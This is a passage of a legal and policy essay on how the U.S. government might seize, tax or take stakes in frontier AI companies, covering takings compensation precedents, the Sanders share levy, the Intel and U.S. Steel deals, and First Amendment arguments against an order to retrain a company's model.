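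A company that voluntarily shares its model with the government is in a weaker position than one whose weights officials seize. If it hands over a model for testing before release without a written promise of secrecy, the government can compare it to Monsanto in the years when Monsanto had no such promise. The test order, however, offers nothing in exchange for the weights. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to a program that took part of farmers' raisin crops, because the farmers were not trading their raisins for a special government benefit.

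### Government use of patents and copyrights

A separate statute, section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, covers government use of patents and copyrights. If the government uses a patented invention without a license, the owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an order to stop the use. The same applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its consent, and the statute has a similar rule for copyrighted works.

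For an AI company, the statute mostly concerns its training software, which copyright protects if people wrote it, and any methods it has patented. Officials who ran that software to retrain the model under part (c) of the test order would not face a copyright injunction. The statute is also the patent owner's main remedy, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes a patent.

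Section 1498 does not mention trade secrets, so it probably does not cover the weights. It determines only what the owner can claim after the government has used the software, and does not authorize anyone to enter an office and take it.

### Paying for a temporary seizure

The owners would keep title under the test order, so the government would owe them compensation for using the business, not for buying it. The main rules for calculating that compensation come from the wartime seizures of the 1940s.

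In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, a family company with 180 employees, to wash soldiers' clothes. The Army acted under a statute, kept most of the workers, and had one of the owners stay on as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers for more than three years. A jury awarded it rent of $70,000 a year, plus $45,776 for damage to the plant and machinery beyond ordinary wear. The company also wanted to be paid for the customers it had lost.

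The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the company, five to four, in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). It held that the company had lost going-concern value, the part of a business's worth that comes from its customers and organization rather than its buildings and machines. An owner who sells a site for good can usually move and keep the customers, but a laundry that expects its plant back next year cannot sensibly buy another one, so it loses customers while it waits. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the Army had never used the customer lists and should not have to pay for them.

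Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, required the company to prove the value with solid evidence and limited its recovery to what temporary control of the customers was worth. But he accepted that a business can have going-concern value even while it loses money, which would help an AI company.

He also explained that compensation measures what the owner has lost, not the property's special value to the government. Farmland and a swamp may make equally good firing ranges, but the Army must pay more for the farmland because its owner gives up more. Likewise, the Pentagon would not have to pay more for a model because it considered the model indispensable to national defense. Otherwise an owner could charge whatever the government was desperate enough to pay. In another 1949 case, over a steam tug, the justices excluded from compensation the part of a price increase that the government's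 own wartime demand had caused. An AI company could still point to what banks and software companies pay for its model, since they are part of the ordinary market.

*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) concerned a business that lost money while the government held it. In May 1943 the government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. The managers stayed on as government agents, and each mine had to fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property". The government later argued that it had not taken anything, but all nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. A federal manager like the one in part (b) of the test order would make the taking even clearer.

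The justices disagreed about how much the government owed Pewee. The company's mine had lost $36,128.96 under government control, and a lower court had awarded $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to the government. Four justices thought that whoever runs a business should keep the profits and bear the losses, even if the owner would have lost more. Four others would have awarded nothing because Pewee had not shown that the seizure left it worse off. Justice Reed cast the deciding vote for the award, reasoning that the government should cover only the losses it had caused. Lower courts would probably follow his reasoning because it was the narrowest ground for the result.

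### A hypothetical six-month seizure

Suppose a president lawfully seized a company with Anthropic's finances and held it for six months. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026) and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). At that rate, the seized company would have revenue of $34 billion and an operating loss of about $1.1 billion over the six months. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at the price of its initial public offering in November (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

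The percentages in the table are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | Third-quarter result, doubled | None (a loss of $1.1 billion) |
| Rent based on earnings | 25 percent of $34 billion, left after the cost of serving customers | $8.5 billion |
| Rent based on the company's value | 8 percent a year on $1.5 trillion, for half a year | $60 billion |
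| Lasting loss of business value | 20 percent of $1.5 trillion | $300 billion |

A fast-growing company has no current profit to lose because it spends heavily on computing power and research that it expects to pay off later. The government could even argue that it had relieved the owners of a loss. The 1918 formula for compensating railroads, a rent based on past income, would give such a company nothing.

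The two rents differ because a company can lose money for its owners and still be worth renting. A six-month tenant could sell access to the existing model without paying to develop the next one. But it would not pay $60 billion, because the $1.5 trillion valuation reflects profits that investors expect over many years, and most of those profits would still go to the owners. Under *Kimball Laundry*, compensation is what a tenant would probably have paid, which points toward the lower figure. There would be little evidence of that amount, however, since nobody rents out frontier AI companies. In *Pewee Coal*, Reed called the rental value of a working railroad for an uncertain period "an unknowable quantity".

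The lasting loss is the largest and the hardest to recover. Customers may have signed with competitors, researchers may have left, and the next model would be late. In *Kimball Laundry*, the justices refused to base compensation on the change in the laundry's market value from before the seizure to after it, partly because an owner whose property had not lost value might then get nothing. That could easily happen to an AI company. If it was worth $1.5 trillion when officials arrived and $1.6 trillion when they left, it would seem to have gained, even if it would have reached $2 trillion without the seizure.

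The company's best argument might be an analogy to the laundry's damaged machines. If the government must pay for wearing out equipment, it should arguably also pay for returning a business in worse condition. The government would reply that losing customers afterwards is an indirect loss, which the Takings Clause does not normally cover. The Supreme Court has not resolved this for a company whose value lies almost entirely in its future growth, but *Kimball Laundry* is limited to "temporary control", which favors the government.

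Computing bills could cause trouble much sooner. The Associated Press reported that $70 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments fell due within a year. Spread evenly, that comes to $35 billion over six months, slightly more than the total revenue in the example. If officials used the data centers but left the company to pay for them, a rent of $8.5 billion would not keep it solvent. The company would want the government to take over those bills from the first day, because a court award several years later might come too late.

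Compensation would also depend on the valuation date. At the close of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, which would raise the $60 billion rent to $70 billion. A public threat of seizure would probably lower the share price. Courts normally try to exclude changes in value caused by the government's own project, but it would be difficult to separate the effect of the threat from an ordinary fall in AI stocks.

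### Senator Sanders's share levy

The test order might be unlawful even if the president paid for everything. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill raises the opposite problem, because Congress would authorize the government to acquire half of the leading AI companies but pay nothing for them. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on June 18, 2026, the day he introduced it. Sanders would have to introduce it again in the Congress that begins in January.

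The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Each company would pay by issuing enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, the Treasury's stake would be worth $750 billion. The tax would also apply to shares issued later, so that the government kept its half.

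An independent commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. Because the bill covers every class of stock, the government would apparently also get half of any special voting shares, like those that Anthropic's founders and its trust hold.

Under the plan, the government would receive AI shares as a tax, not buy them. People's Policy Project (2026) pointed out that critics who objected to spending public money on the shares had misread the plan. But the plan has a constitutional problem because the government would pay nothing for the shares.

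Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that the levy is an obvious taking because shares are private property, and taking half of them is as much a taking as seizing half of someone's house. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York required a building owner to accept a cable box on the roof. In Reason, he also rejects calling the levy a tax, because a major aim of the plan is to give the government control. He argues that if the label were enough to avoid a taking, the government could take over a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land.

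Somin published this on June 5, two weeks before Sanders introduced the bill. He was responding to a newspaper article, not the bill's text, which requires companies to issue new shares and does not take existing ones.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose proposal Sanders adapted, reply in *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) that the government may tax property without paying for it as long as it spends the proceeds on the general welfare. Issuing new shares would dilute the old ones, but investors would keep every share they had. The professors also answer the objection that a tax must be paid in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the professors note that the Court considered the shells "ordinary articles of commerce" and argue that company shares are similar.

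The oyster case shows that a tax need not be paid in cash. But Maryland took a tenth of the oyster shells, whereas a tax paid in shares could also give the government votes and board seats. The dilution argument is also more formal than substantive, because an investor whose stake falls from 10 percent to 5 percent loses half of the stake's value and half of its votes.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits and describe how courts tell taxes from takings. Courts are more likely to treat a levy as a tax if it covers a broad group and pays for general public purposes, and as a taking if it targets particular property. The bill fits the first two criteria fairly well. It covers data center operators, chipmakers and robotics companies as well as AI developers, and Congress could spend the proceeds on health care, housing or direct payments.

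The professors say the most substantial hurdle is that the government would demand one particular asset, because courts accept a demand for money more readily than a demand for something money cannot simply replace. They reply that investors often treat publicly traded stock like cash. That has reasonably described Anthropic's ordinary shares since November, but it does not fit OpenAI's shares, which had no public market in early December, or special shares that exist to control a board.

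The bill might also raise less money than its supporters expect. It would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year without having to sell any shares. That would be $350 billion a year at the fund's expected size of $7 trillion (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). But Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise cash. He supports public control and sees the plan's regulatory potential as its main advantage. Many taxes, including those on tobacco, have regulatory aims, but a levy that gives the government a lot of control and little money is harder to defend as a tax.

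Somin is probably right about the bill as written, though the case is closer than he suggests. The raisin program that the Supreme Court rejected in 2015 demanded 47 percent of the crop in one year, and the farmers won even though they kept a right to some of the proceeds. The government did not defend that program as a tax, so the decision is not conclusive. Congress could improve the bill's chances in court by accepting nonvoting shares or letting companies pay the same amount in cash, although few companies could raise hundreds of billions of dollars.

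Those changes would not remove another objection that Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect, which is that the levy is a "direct tax." The Constitution requires Congress to divide any direct tax among the states by population, and a tax on owning property is the classic example. The bill calls its levy an excise, a tax on an activity, but the professors concede that it resembles a property tax in economic effect. Dividing it by population would be absurd, because Mississippi's share of the tax would far exceed its share of the country's AI companies.

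If a court found a taking, Congress could keep the shares only by paying what they were worth, about $750 billion for a company the size of Anthropic.

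## Government ownership stakes

If a company agrees to hand over shares, the government avoids most of the compensation problem, and the president needs no federal manager. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Trump administration had used this method to acquire stakes in 40 companies in a little over a year, in industries from chips to nuclear energy. How much control a stake brings depends on the rights attached to it, and it is often unclear which law allows an agency to acquire shares.

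### What shares bring

Shares can carry several rights, and a deal can separate them:

- Economic interest: a claim on dividends and on the money from selling the shares.
- Votes: a say in electing directors and in a few big decisions, such as a merger.
- Board seats: places among the directors, who choose the chief executive and approve major plans. A director sees confidential information but has only one vote, and owes a legal duty to the company and all its shareholders.
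- Golden share: a special share that gives the government a veto over named company decisions.

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has 1,000 ordinary shares. It pays $10 billion in dividends this year, and its managers want to sell it to a foreign buyer.

| Government's holding | Value | Dividend | Can it block the sale? | Can it have the model retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 shares without votes (5 percent) | $50 billion | $500 million | No | No |
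| 50 shares with votes (5 percent) | $50 billion | $500 million | Only if the other owners are almost evenly split | No |
| One golden share covering foreign sales | Nothing | None | Yes | No |
| 510 shares with votes (51 percent) | $510 billion | $5.1 billion | Yes | Yes, through the directors it elects |

A 5 percent stake without votes would be worth $50 billion but would give the government no power over the sale. The golden share would let the government block the sale even if all 1,000 ordinary shares voted in favor. But the government could veto only the decisions listed in the company's charter or a contract, and it could not use the veto to force anyone to act.

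A majority of the votes would let a president achieve parts (b) and (c) of the test order without a seizure. The government would elect directors, and they would appoint a new chief executive, who would tell the staff to retrain the model. At Anthropic, a majority of the ordinary shares would not be enough, because its founders and its trust hold special voting shares.

### AIG and the Starr case

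The US government has taken a controlling stake in a giant company before. In September 2008 the insurer AIG was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it up to $85 billion, but demanded a 79.9 percent stake with proportional voting rights. AIG's board accepted, and the government chose a new chief executive. AIG survived, and the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012.

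Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled in *Starr International Co. v. United States* that the stake was an illegal exaction, meaning the government had obtained property by violating a law. He held that the emergency-lending statute let the Federal Reserve charge interest but not take a borrower's shares, even with the board's agreement.

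Wheeler nevertheless awarded no damages. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have become worthless, so the shareholders were better off with a fifth of a company that survived.

In May 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the finding of illegality, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue, and that Starr could not bring it directly for the shareholders. The court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve could take the shares. Wheeler's opinion is still worth reading for its reasoning, but other courts do not have to follow it.

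A president could not easily repeat the AIG rescue with a failing AI company. In 2010 Congress limited the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to programs open to many borrowers, so a rescue of one company would probably need money from Congress.

### The U.S. Steel golden share

In June 2025 President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel after the companies gave the government a golden share. The share allows the government to appoint a board member and veto decisions that would cut jobs or scale back investment, according to NTD's *US Seeks Intel Stake in Exchange for Federal Grants*. According to Lawfare, the arrangement is perpetual and also covers moving the company's legal home abroad.

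The government's golden share in U.S. Steel has no economic value, but it has already affected the business. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned its chief executive that Trump would use the share.

The legal basis for the golden share is fairly good. The president can block a foreign purchase of an American company, and Congress has let the committee of officials that reviews such purchases impose "any agreement or condition" that reduces a national security risk arising from the purchase. Lawfare notes that this wording neither mentions golden shares nor rules them out, and that the companies could have abandoned the sale.

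This law would be less useful against an American AI company that is not for sale. Officials can review some foreign funds' investments in AI companies, but any condition they impose has to address a risk that the investment itself creates. A small purchase by a foreign fund would hardly justify a permanent government veto over which models the company releases.

### Intel: many shares, few formal powers

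The Intel deal of August 2025 gave the government far more stock but much less formal power. Under the terms described in Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel $3.2 billion from a military program and the remaining $5.7 billion of a grant under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. It also released Intel from its obligations under the grant as far as the law allowed. In return, Intel issued 433 million shares, 9.9 percent of the company.

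Commerce must vote those shares for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions, so its votes strengthen Intel's existing leadership. Commerce also received a warrant that lets it buy another 4.9 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, before late August 2030. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reported that the government's original investment had gained 375 percent by August 2026. If Intel's share price stayed that high, the warrant would make giving up majority ownership of the foundry very expensive for Intel's other shareholders, even though the government has no veto.

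Lutnick defended the plan in August 2025 as a way to get taxpayers a return. He said it would bring no "governance" rights and was "just converting what was a grant under Biden" into shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025). The voting terms mostly support his claim about governance. But a year later, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Lutnick while preparing to announce a $15 billion sale of new stock, and Lutnick approved of the idea. Executives often consult big shareholders about such sales, but Lutnick also runs a department that awards grants and issues export licenses.

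### The shareholder's lawsuit

Intel agreed to the deal after two weeks of pressure. On August 7, 2025, Trump publicly demanded Tan's resignation over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump later said that Tan had arrived "wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents that WIRED had reported on. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Intel's minutes record that the financial terms, as they stood, were not attractive to the company. The directors approved the deal two days later.

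Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department on March 5, 2026. His main claims are these:

- No authority: no law lets Commerce acquire stock in a publicly traded company such as Intel, so the contract is void.
- No real payment: Intel received only money that it had already earned or had a right to receive.
- Breach of duty: the directors feared public attacks like the one on Tan, and did not consider refusing, raising money elsewhere or suing for the grants.
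- Self-interest: the voting agreement helps the directors keep their seats.

He wants the court to cancel the government's shares. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

Trump's August 25 boast that he had "PAID ZERO" for the stock supports Paisner's second claim, but the claim is weaker than it looks because Intel benefited from receiving the rest of its grant early without having to meet all of its commitments. By late June 2025, Intel had requested only $850 million that it had earned but not yet received. Most of the remaining grant depended on construction milestones, and Intel had delayed its Ohio factory. Lawfare points out that Commerce could have tried to recover money if Intel missed its commitments.

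The claim about authority is more serious. Intel told investors that a court or another part of the government could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

Paisner has also avoided the problem that defeated Starr's case, because he is suing on Intel's behalf. But a company's board normally decides whether the company sues, so he has to persuade the court that it would have been pointless to ask directors who had approved the deal to challenge it.

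The Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware state court to federal court on April 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that on May 21, Intel, its directors and the government all asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it. Stan reported that Andrews would hear the case on December 10, so in early December no judge had yet decided whether the government may own the shares.

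### Which laws let agencies acquire shares

Congress has given only a few agencies clear authority to invest in companies. *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (Taylor-Kale, 2026) names the Small Business Administration and the International Development Finance Corporation. The corporation may buy only minority stakes, and its purpose is economic development around the world, so a California AI developer would be an odd investment for it.

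For most other deals the administration has to rely on general language. Lawfare's analysis, published the week after the Intel deal, identifies two likely sources:

- Intel: Commerce may enter contracts and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. The CHIPS Act lets it give companies financial assistance and does not mention shares.
- MP Materials: in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to take 15 percent of this rare-earth mining company, probably under Title III of the Defense Production Act. The funding powers in that title apply "without regard to the limitations of existing law", but officials can spend only money that Congress has provided.

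Lawfare concluded that the Intel deal probably complied with the letter of the law but seemed contrary to its spirit. Later writers were more critical. Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official who thinks government stakes can be useful, calls the administration's reading of these laws potentially illegal. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press 2026) finds that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its investments and that the likely ones do not support them.

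Congress's past practice supports the critics. It passed laws specifically to let the government receive shares, or rights to buy them, in the 2008 bank rescues and the 2020 airline aid. The Supreme Court drew conclusions from a similar pattern in the tariff case. But the Senate's failure to adopt a 2022 amendment by Senators Sanders and Warren proves little. The amendment would have required the Commerce Department to take shares or warrants from companies that received chip grants, and a senator could vote against requiring this while still wanting to allow it.

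The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 might also limit large stakes. It requires agencies to have specific authority from Congress to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency". A 5 or 10 percent stake is unlikely to violate the law, but buying most of an AI company to run it as a government laboratory might.

An agency that wanted shares in an AI company would have trouble using any of these laws. The CHIPS Act funds chip production and research, not the training of language models. Title III covers "critical technology" items, which might include a model, but Congress would still have to provide the money for a purchase. If the company gave its shares away, the agency would need authority to accept them. Treasury may accept gifts that reduce the public debt, but it must sell donated shares, so the government would not keep a stake. Commerce may accept property that helps it do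 its work, but it would have to explain how tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI stock does that.

According to Lawfare, the government's biggest advantage is practical, because a company that has agreed to a deal is unlikely to challenge it. A competitor, a company that lost a grant after refusing a deal, or a shareholder like Paisner might sue, but each would first have to show a right to bring the case.

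### The proposals of June and July 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump proposed a partnership that would give the public a stake in leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the possibility on June 5. Senator Sanders wanted a law giving the public half of each company.

OpenAI then made the government a much smaller offer of 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to *OpenAI Offers US Government a $42 Billion Slice of Itself* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Financial Times. Sam Altman pitched the idea directly to Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to contribute similar stakes. If they all did, OpenAI would not be at a disadvantage to its rivals, and the government would have less reason to favor any one company.

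The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and noted the growing political pressure. Altman has argued that a public financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. He may also have seen giving up 5 percent as a way to avoid giving up 50 percent.

As far as public reports show, neither proposal had led to a transfer of shares by early December. In November, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) still described OpenAI's plan as a proposal from Altman.

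### Was the consent real?

A company that depends on the government for grants, licenses or contracts may feel that it cannot refuse the government an ownership stake, but that feeling alone does not prove duress. Under *Fruhauf Southwest Garment Co. v. United States*, a 1953 case about an Army clothing contract, a company claiming duress must show that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that it had no alternative, and that the government's coercive acts put it in that position. Courts generally do not treat hard bargaining, or a threat to do something lawful, as duress.

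AIG would have had trouble proving duress in 2008 because, although it had no good alternative, the government had not caused its shortage of cash. U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel would also have had trouble, because they could have dropped their deal and the president had the legal power to block it.

Intel would have had a better case, because government officials had created much of the pressure and Shapiro's words are more explicit evidence of it than most companies could offer. But Intel could have gone to court, and its finance chief had called the grant agreement "ironclad" in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* notes that all four law firms targeted by Trump's punitive orders had defeated them in court. Intel's own law firm, Skadden, had instead made a deal with the administration that included free legal work. A judge could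 reasonably conclude that Intel had a choice and preferred the money.

OpenAI's position was different because, by these accounts, Altman suggested the stake himself. The month before, the government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and restricted Anthropic's best models, so Altman did not need a threat to understand what officials could do to his company. Such unspoken pressure may be the most effective kind, and it would be almost impossible to prove in court.

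A company that refused to hand over shares could also invoke a rule from building-permit cases. The Supreme Court has held that officials may demand property in exchange for a permit only if the demand relates to the harm the permit is meant to prevent and is roughly proportional to it. In 2013 the Court applied this rule in favor of a Florida landowner who had refused such a demand. If Commerce wanted 5 percent of an AI company in return for an export license, the company could argue that giving up the shares would do nothing to keep its model away from hostile governments. The argument is sensible, but the Court developed the rule for land and has not extended it to corporate stock. The First Amendment rule against coercive threats would help only if officials were trying to punish or suppress speech.

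Even genuine consent does not give an agency a power that Congress withheld. Wheeler took this view of the AIG deal. For the same reason, Paisner could win by showing that the government lacked authority, even if the court finds that Intel's directors bargained freely.

### Profits or conduct

People who favor government stakes often want both a share of AI's profits for the public and some influence over what the companies do. Wu asks which forms of ownership spread the economic gains and which strengthen public oversight, and the answers can differ. Nonvoting shares would spread the gains, as would an ordinary tax. A golden share or a safety law would do more for oversight than a large block of nonvoting stock.

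If the government sold a $42.6 billion stake and distributed the proceeds, each American would receive a one-time payment of about $125. That might still be worth having, and the stake could grow in value, but a payment of that size would not support people who had lost their jobs to AI.

The debate over the existing stakes shows how easily the two aims get mixed up. Klaassen calls the government's investments bids for control. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) complain in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of such deals. A letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), objected that Intel had received billions "with no meaningful strings attached". Klaassen and the letter may both be right about Intel, because its contract gives the government almost no say, but officials' other powers give Tan good reason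 to keep them happy.

Owning shares can make it harder for the government to regulate a company. If a long safety review cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, giving officials who had promised voters a return a reason to avoid the review. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would reduce favoritism among them, but the government would still lose money whenever it slowed the industry. A golden share without economic value avoids this conflict.

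In the test order, the military wants the company to act differently, so dividends would not help it. A golden share might let the president block a merger or a foreign sale until the company agreed to retrain its model. But that would be another form of indirect pressure, like threatening to withhold export licenses, and the company's engineers would still have to be willing to do the work.

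## Forced retraining and the staff's freedom to leave

Part (c) of the test order would have the company's staff build a model its owners have refused to make, and part (b) would keep them at work under a federal manager. The company could object that retraining forces it to express views it rejects. The engineers could simply resign, and the government has very little power to stop them.

### The free-speech argument

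The First Amendment prevents the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag. An AI company could extend that principle to retraining as follows:

1. The people who train a model choose its values, and those choices are expression.
2. An order to train the model differently makes them express values they reject.
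3. The government may compel expression only with a very strong justification.
4. The military's wish for fewer restrictions is not strong enough.

On the first premise, Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, looks for expression at three stages: Anthropic's staff write a long document, which the company calls a constitution, about how Claude should behave; they train the model on it; and the model produces outputs. Writing the document is plainly speech. Özden, then a law student, argues that training is expressive too, because people must judge whether the model refuses too often and when to stop training before it becomes preachy. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, similarly treats the choice of training data, goals and guardrails as editorial control.

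Both arguments draw on recent Supreme Court cases, and Barthold's rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how social media platforms remove and rank posts. Justice Kagan compared a platform's selection of posts to a newspaper's editing, in an opinion that, according to Reason, four other justices joined in full. But the justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Kagan also did not address feeds that respond only to what users click on.

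Justice Barrett thought that if people decide to remove certain posts and write an algorithm to find them, the removal is protected, even when most of it happens "without a person in the loop", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. She was less sure about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what counts as hateful, and she asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" had then made the choice. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* interprets the separate opinions to mean that decisions by black-box algorithms may receive less protection.

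A ban on helping with mass surveillance that staff wrote down and deliberately trained into a model is close to Barrett's protected example, while a refusal that emerged from the training data by accident is closer to her doubtful one. The first premise is therefore reasonably strong for the test order, which targets deliberate restrictions. It is much weaker for ordinary technical work, such as making a model better at recognizing ships in satellite photographs.

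Older cases about computer code give the company less help. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but held that what the code does when it runs is not. It upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Model weights are also harder to treat as speech than source code, which people can read, because nobody reads billions of weights to learn Anthropic's views on surveillance. Özden answers that moral content keeps its protection when someone puts it into a website's code, so it should keep that protection in weights too. But visitors to a website see its message on the page, whereas users of a model see its outputs, and it is unclear whose speech those are.

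### Whose speech is a model's output?

The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, because a company that builds a model that can produce almost any output does not communicate a particular message when the model answers a question. A civil liberties coalition disagrees in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic. The brief argues that Claude's answers follow from human editorial directions, and that forcing a company to remove safeguards is like telling a newspaper what to print.

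Courts have barely begun to answer the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that stage to hold that the words were speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts the ruling with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in which a Georgia court treated ChatGPT's output much like a publisher's statement. According to FIRE, a federal judge in California applied First Amendment scrutiny to claims by xAI in March 2026, but that case concerned a law on disclosing training data.

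Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs deserve protection. He may be right, and readers' right to receive information is a good reason to protect them. But that right would do little to help the company in the test order, because the military would be reading the new model's answers, and it wants them changed.

### Whether retraining compels anyone to speak

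Özden treats the training itself as the compelled expression, which avoids the dispute over outputs. The argument relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden reasons that if the state cannot make a designer create a website that contradicts her beliefs, it cannot make Anthropic write a new constitution for Claude and train a model on it.

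The parallel is good, but Colorado had agreed that the designer's websites would be expressive, and the Pentagon would dispute that a model is. The websites would also have celebrated a marriage, while a retrained model might only sort intercepted messages for an analyst.

An order under the Defense Production Act would tell the company to retrain the model, so the company could claim that the government was making it speak. Part (c) of the test order instead puts officials in charge. If they retrain the model in their own name, with staff who are free to quit, the new model arguably expresses the government's views, which the government is free to express. Because the owners would lose control of their business without being made to say anything, a complete takeover could weaken their speech claim. The company would then have to rely more on its property rights and on the lack of a statute.

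The argument that outputs are the company's speech has a similar gap. Özden points out that even under this argument, the Pentagon could arguably force Anthropic to retrain Claude and hand over the weights, because Anthropic would not run the new model.

### How strong a justification the government needs

If retraining does compel speech, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a rule no broader than that purpose needs. National defense is a compelling purpose, but the government would have more trouble showing why it needed this company's staff when competitors had already agreed to its terms.

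FIRE cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to argue that national security does not lower the standard. That is a fair reading, but the government won that case. The justices upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful methods, and gave considerable weight to officials' judgment about the danger.

The company's argument could also protect dangerous training, as Özden illustrates with an imaginary firm whose robot bodyguards kill innocent people. If training a model is speech, a law against knowingly training civilian AI to kill would face strict scrutiny and might fail. But if training had no protection at all, Congress could require every model to express confidence in the president. Özden proposes that lawmakers regulate results instead. If the law said that no civilian robot may kill, the firm could comply by adding a hardware lock or a filter,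 without changing the model's values.

### Buying a tool

The government's best reply is that it wants a tool and does not care what the tool expresses. A chemical company may sincerely object to napalm, but that does not mean its formula expresses an opinion. The main precedent is *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress cut funding to universities whose law schools would not give military recruiters equal access. The schools had to send some emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Court considered that speech incidental to a rule about conduct.

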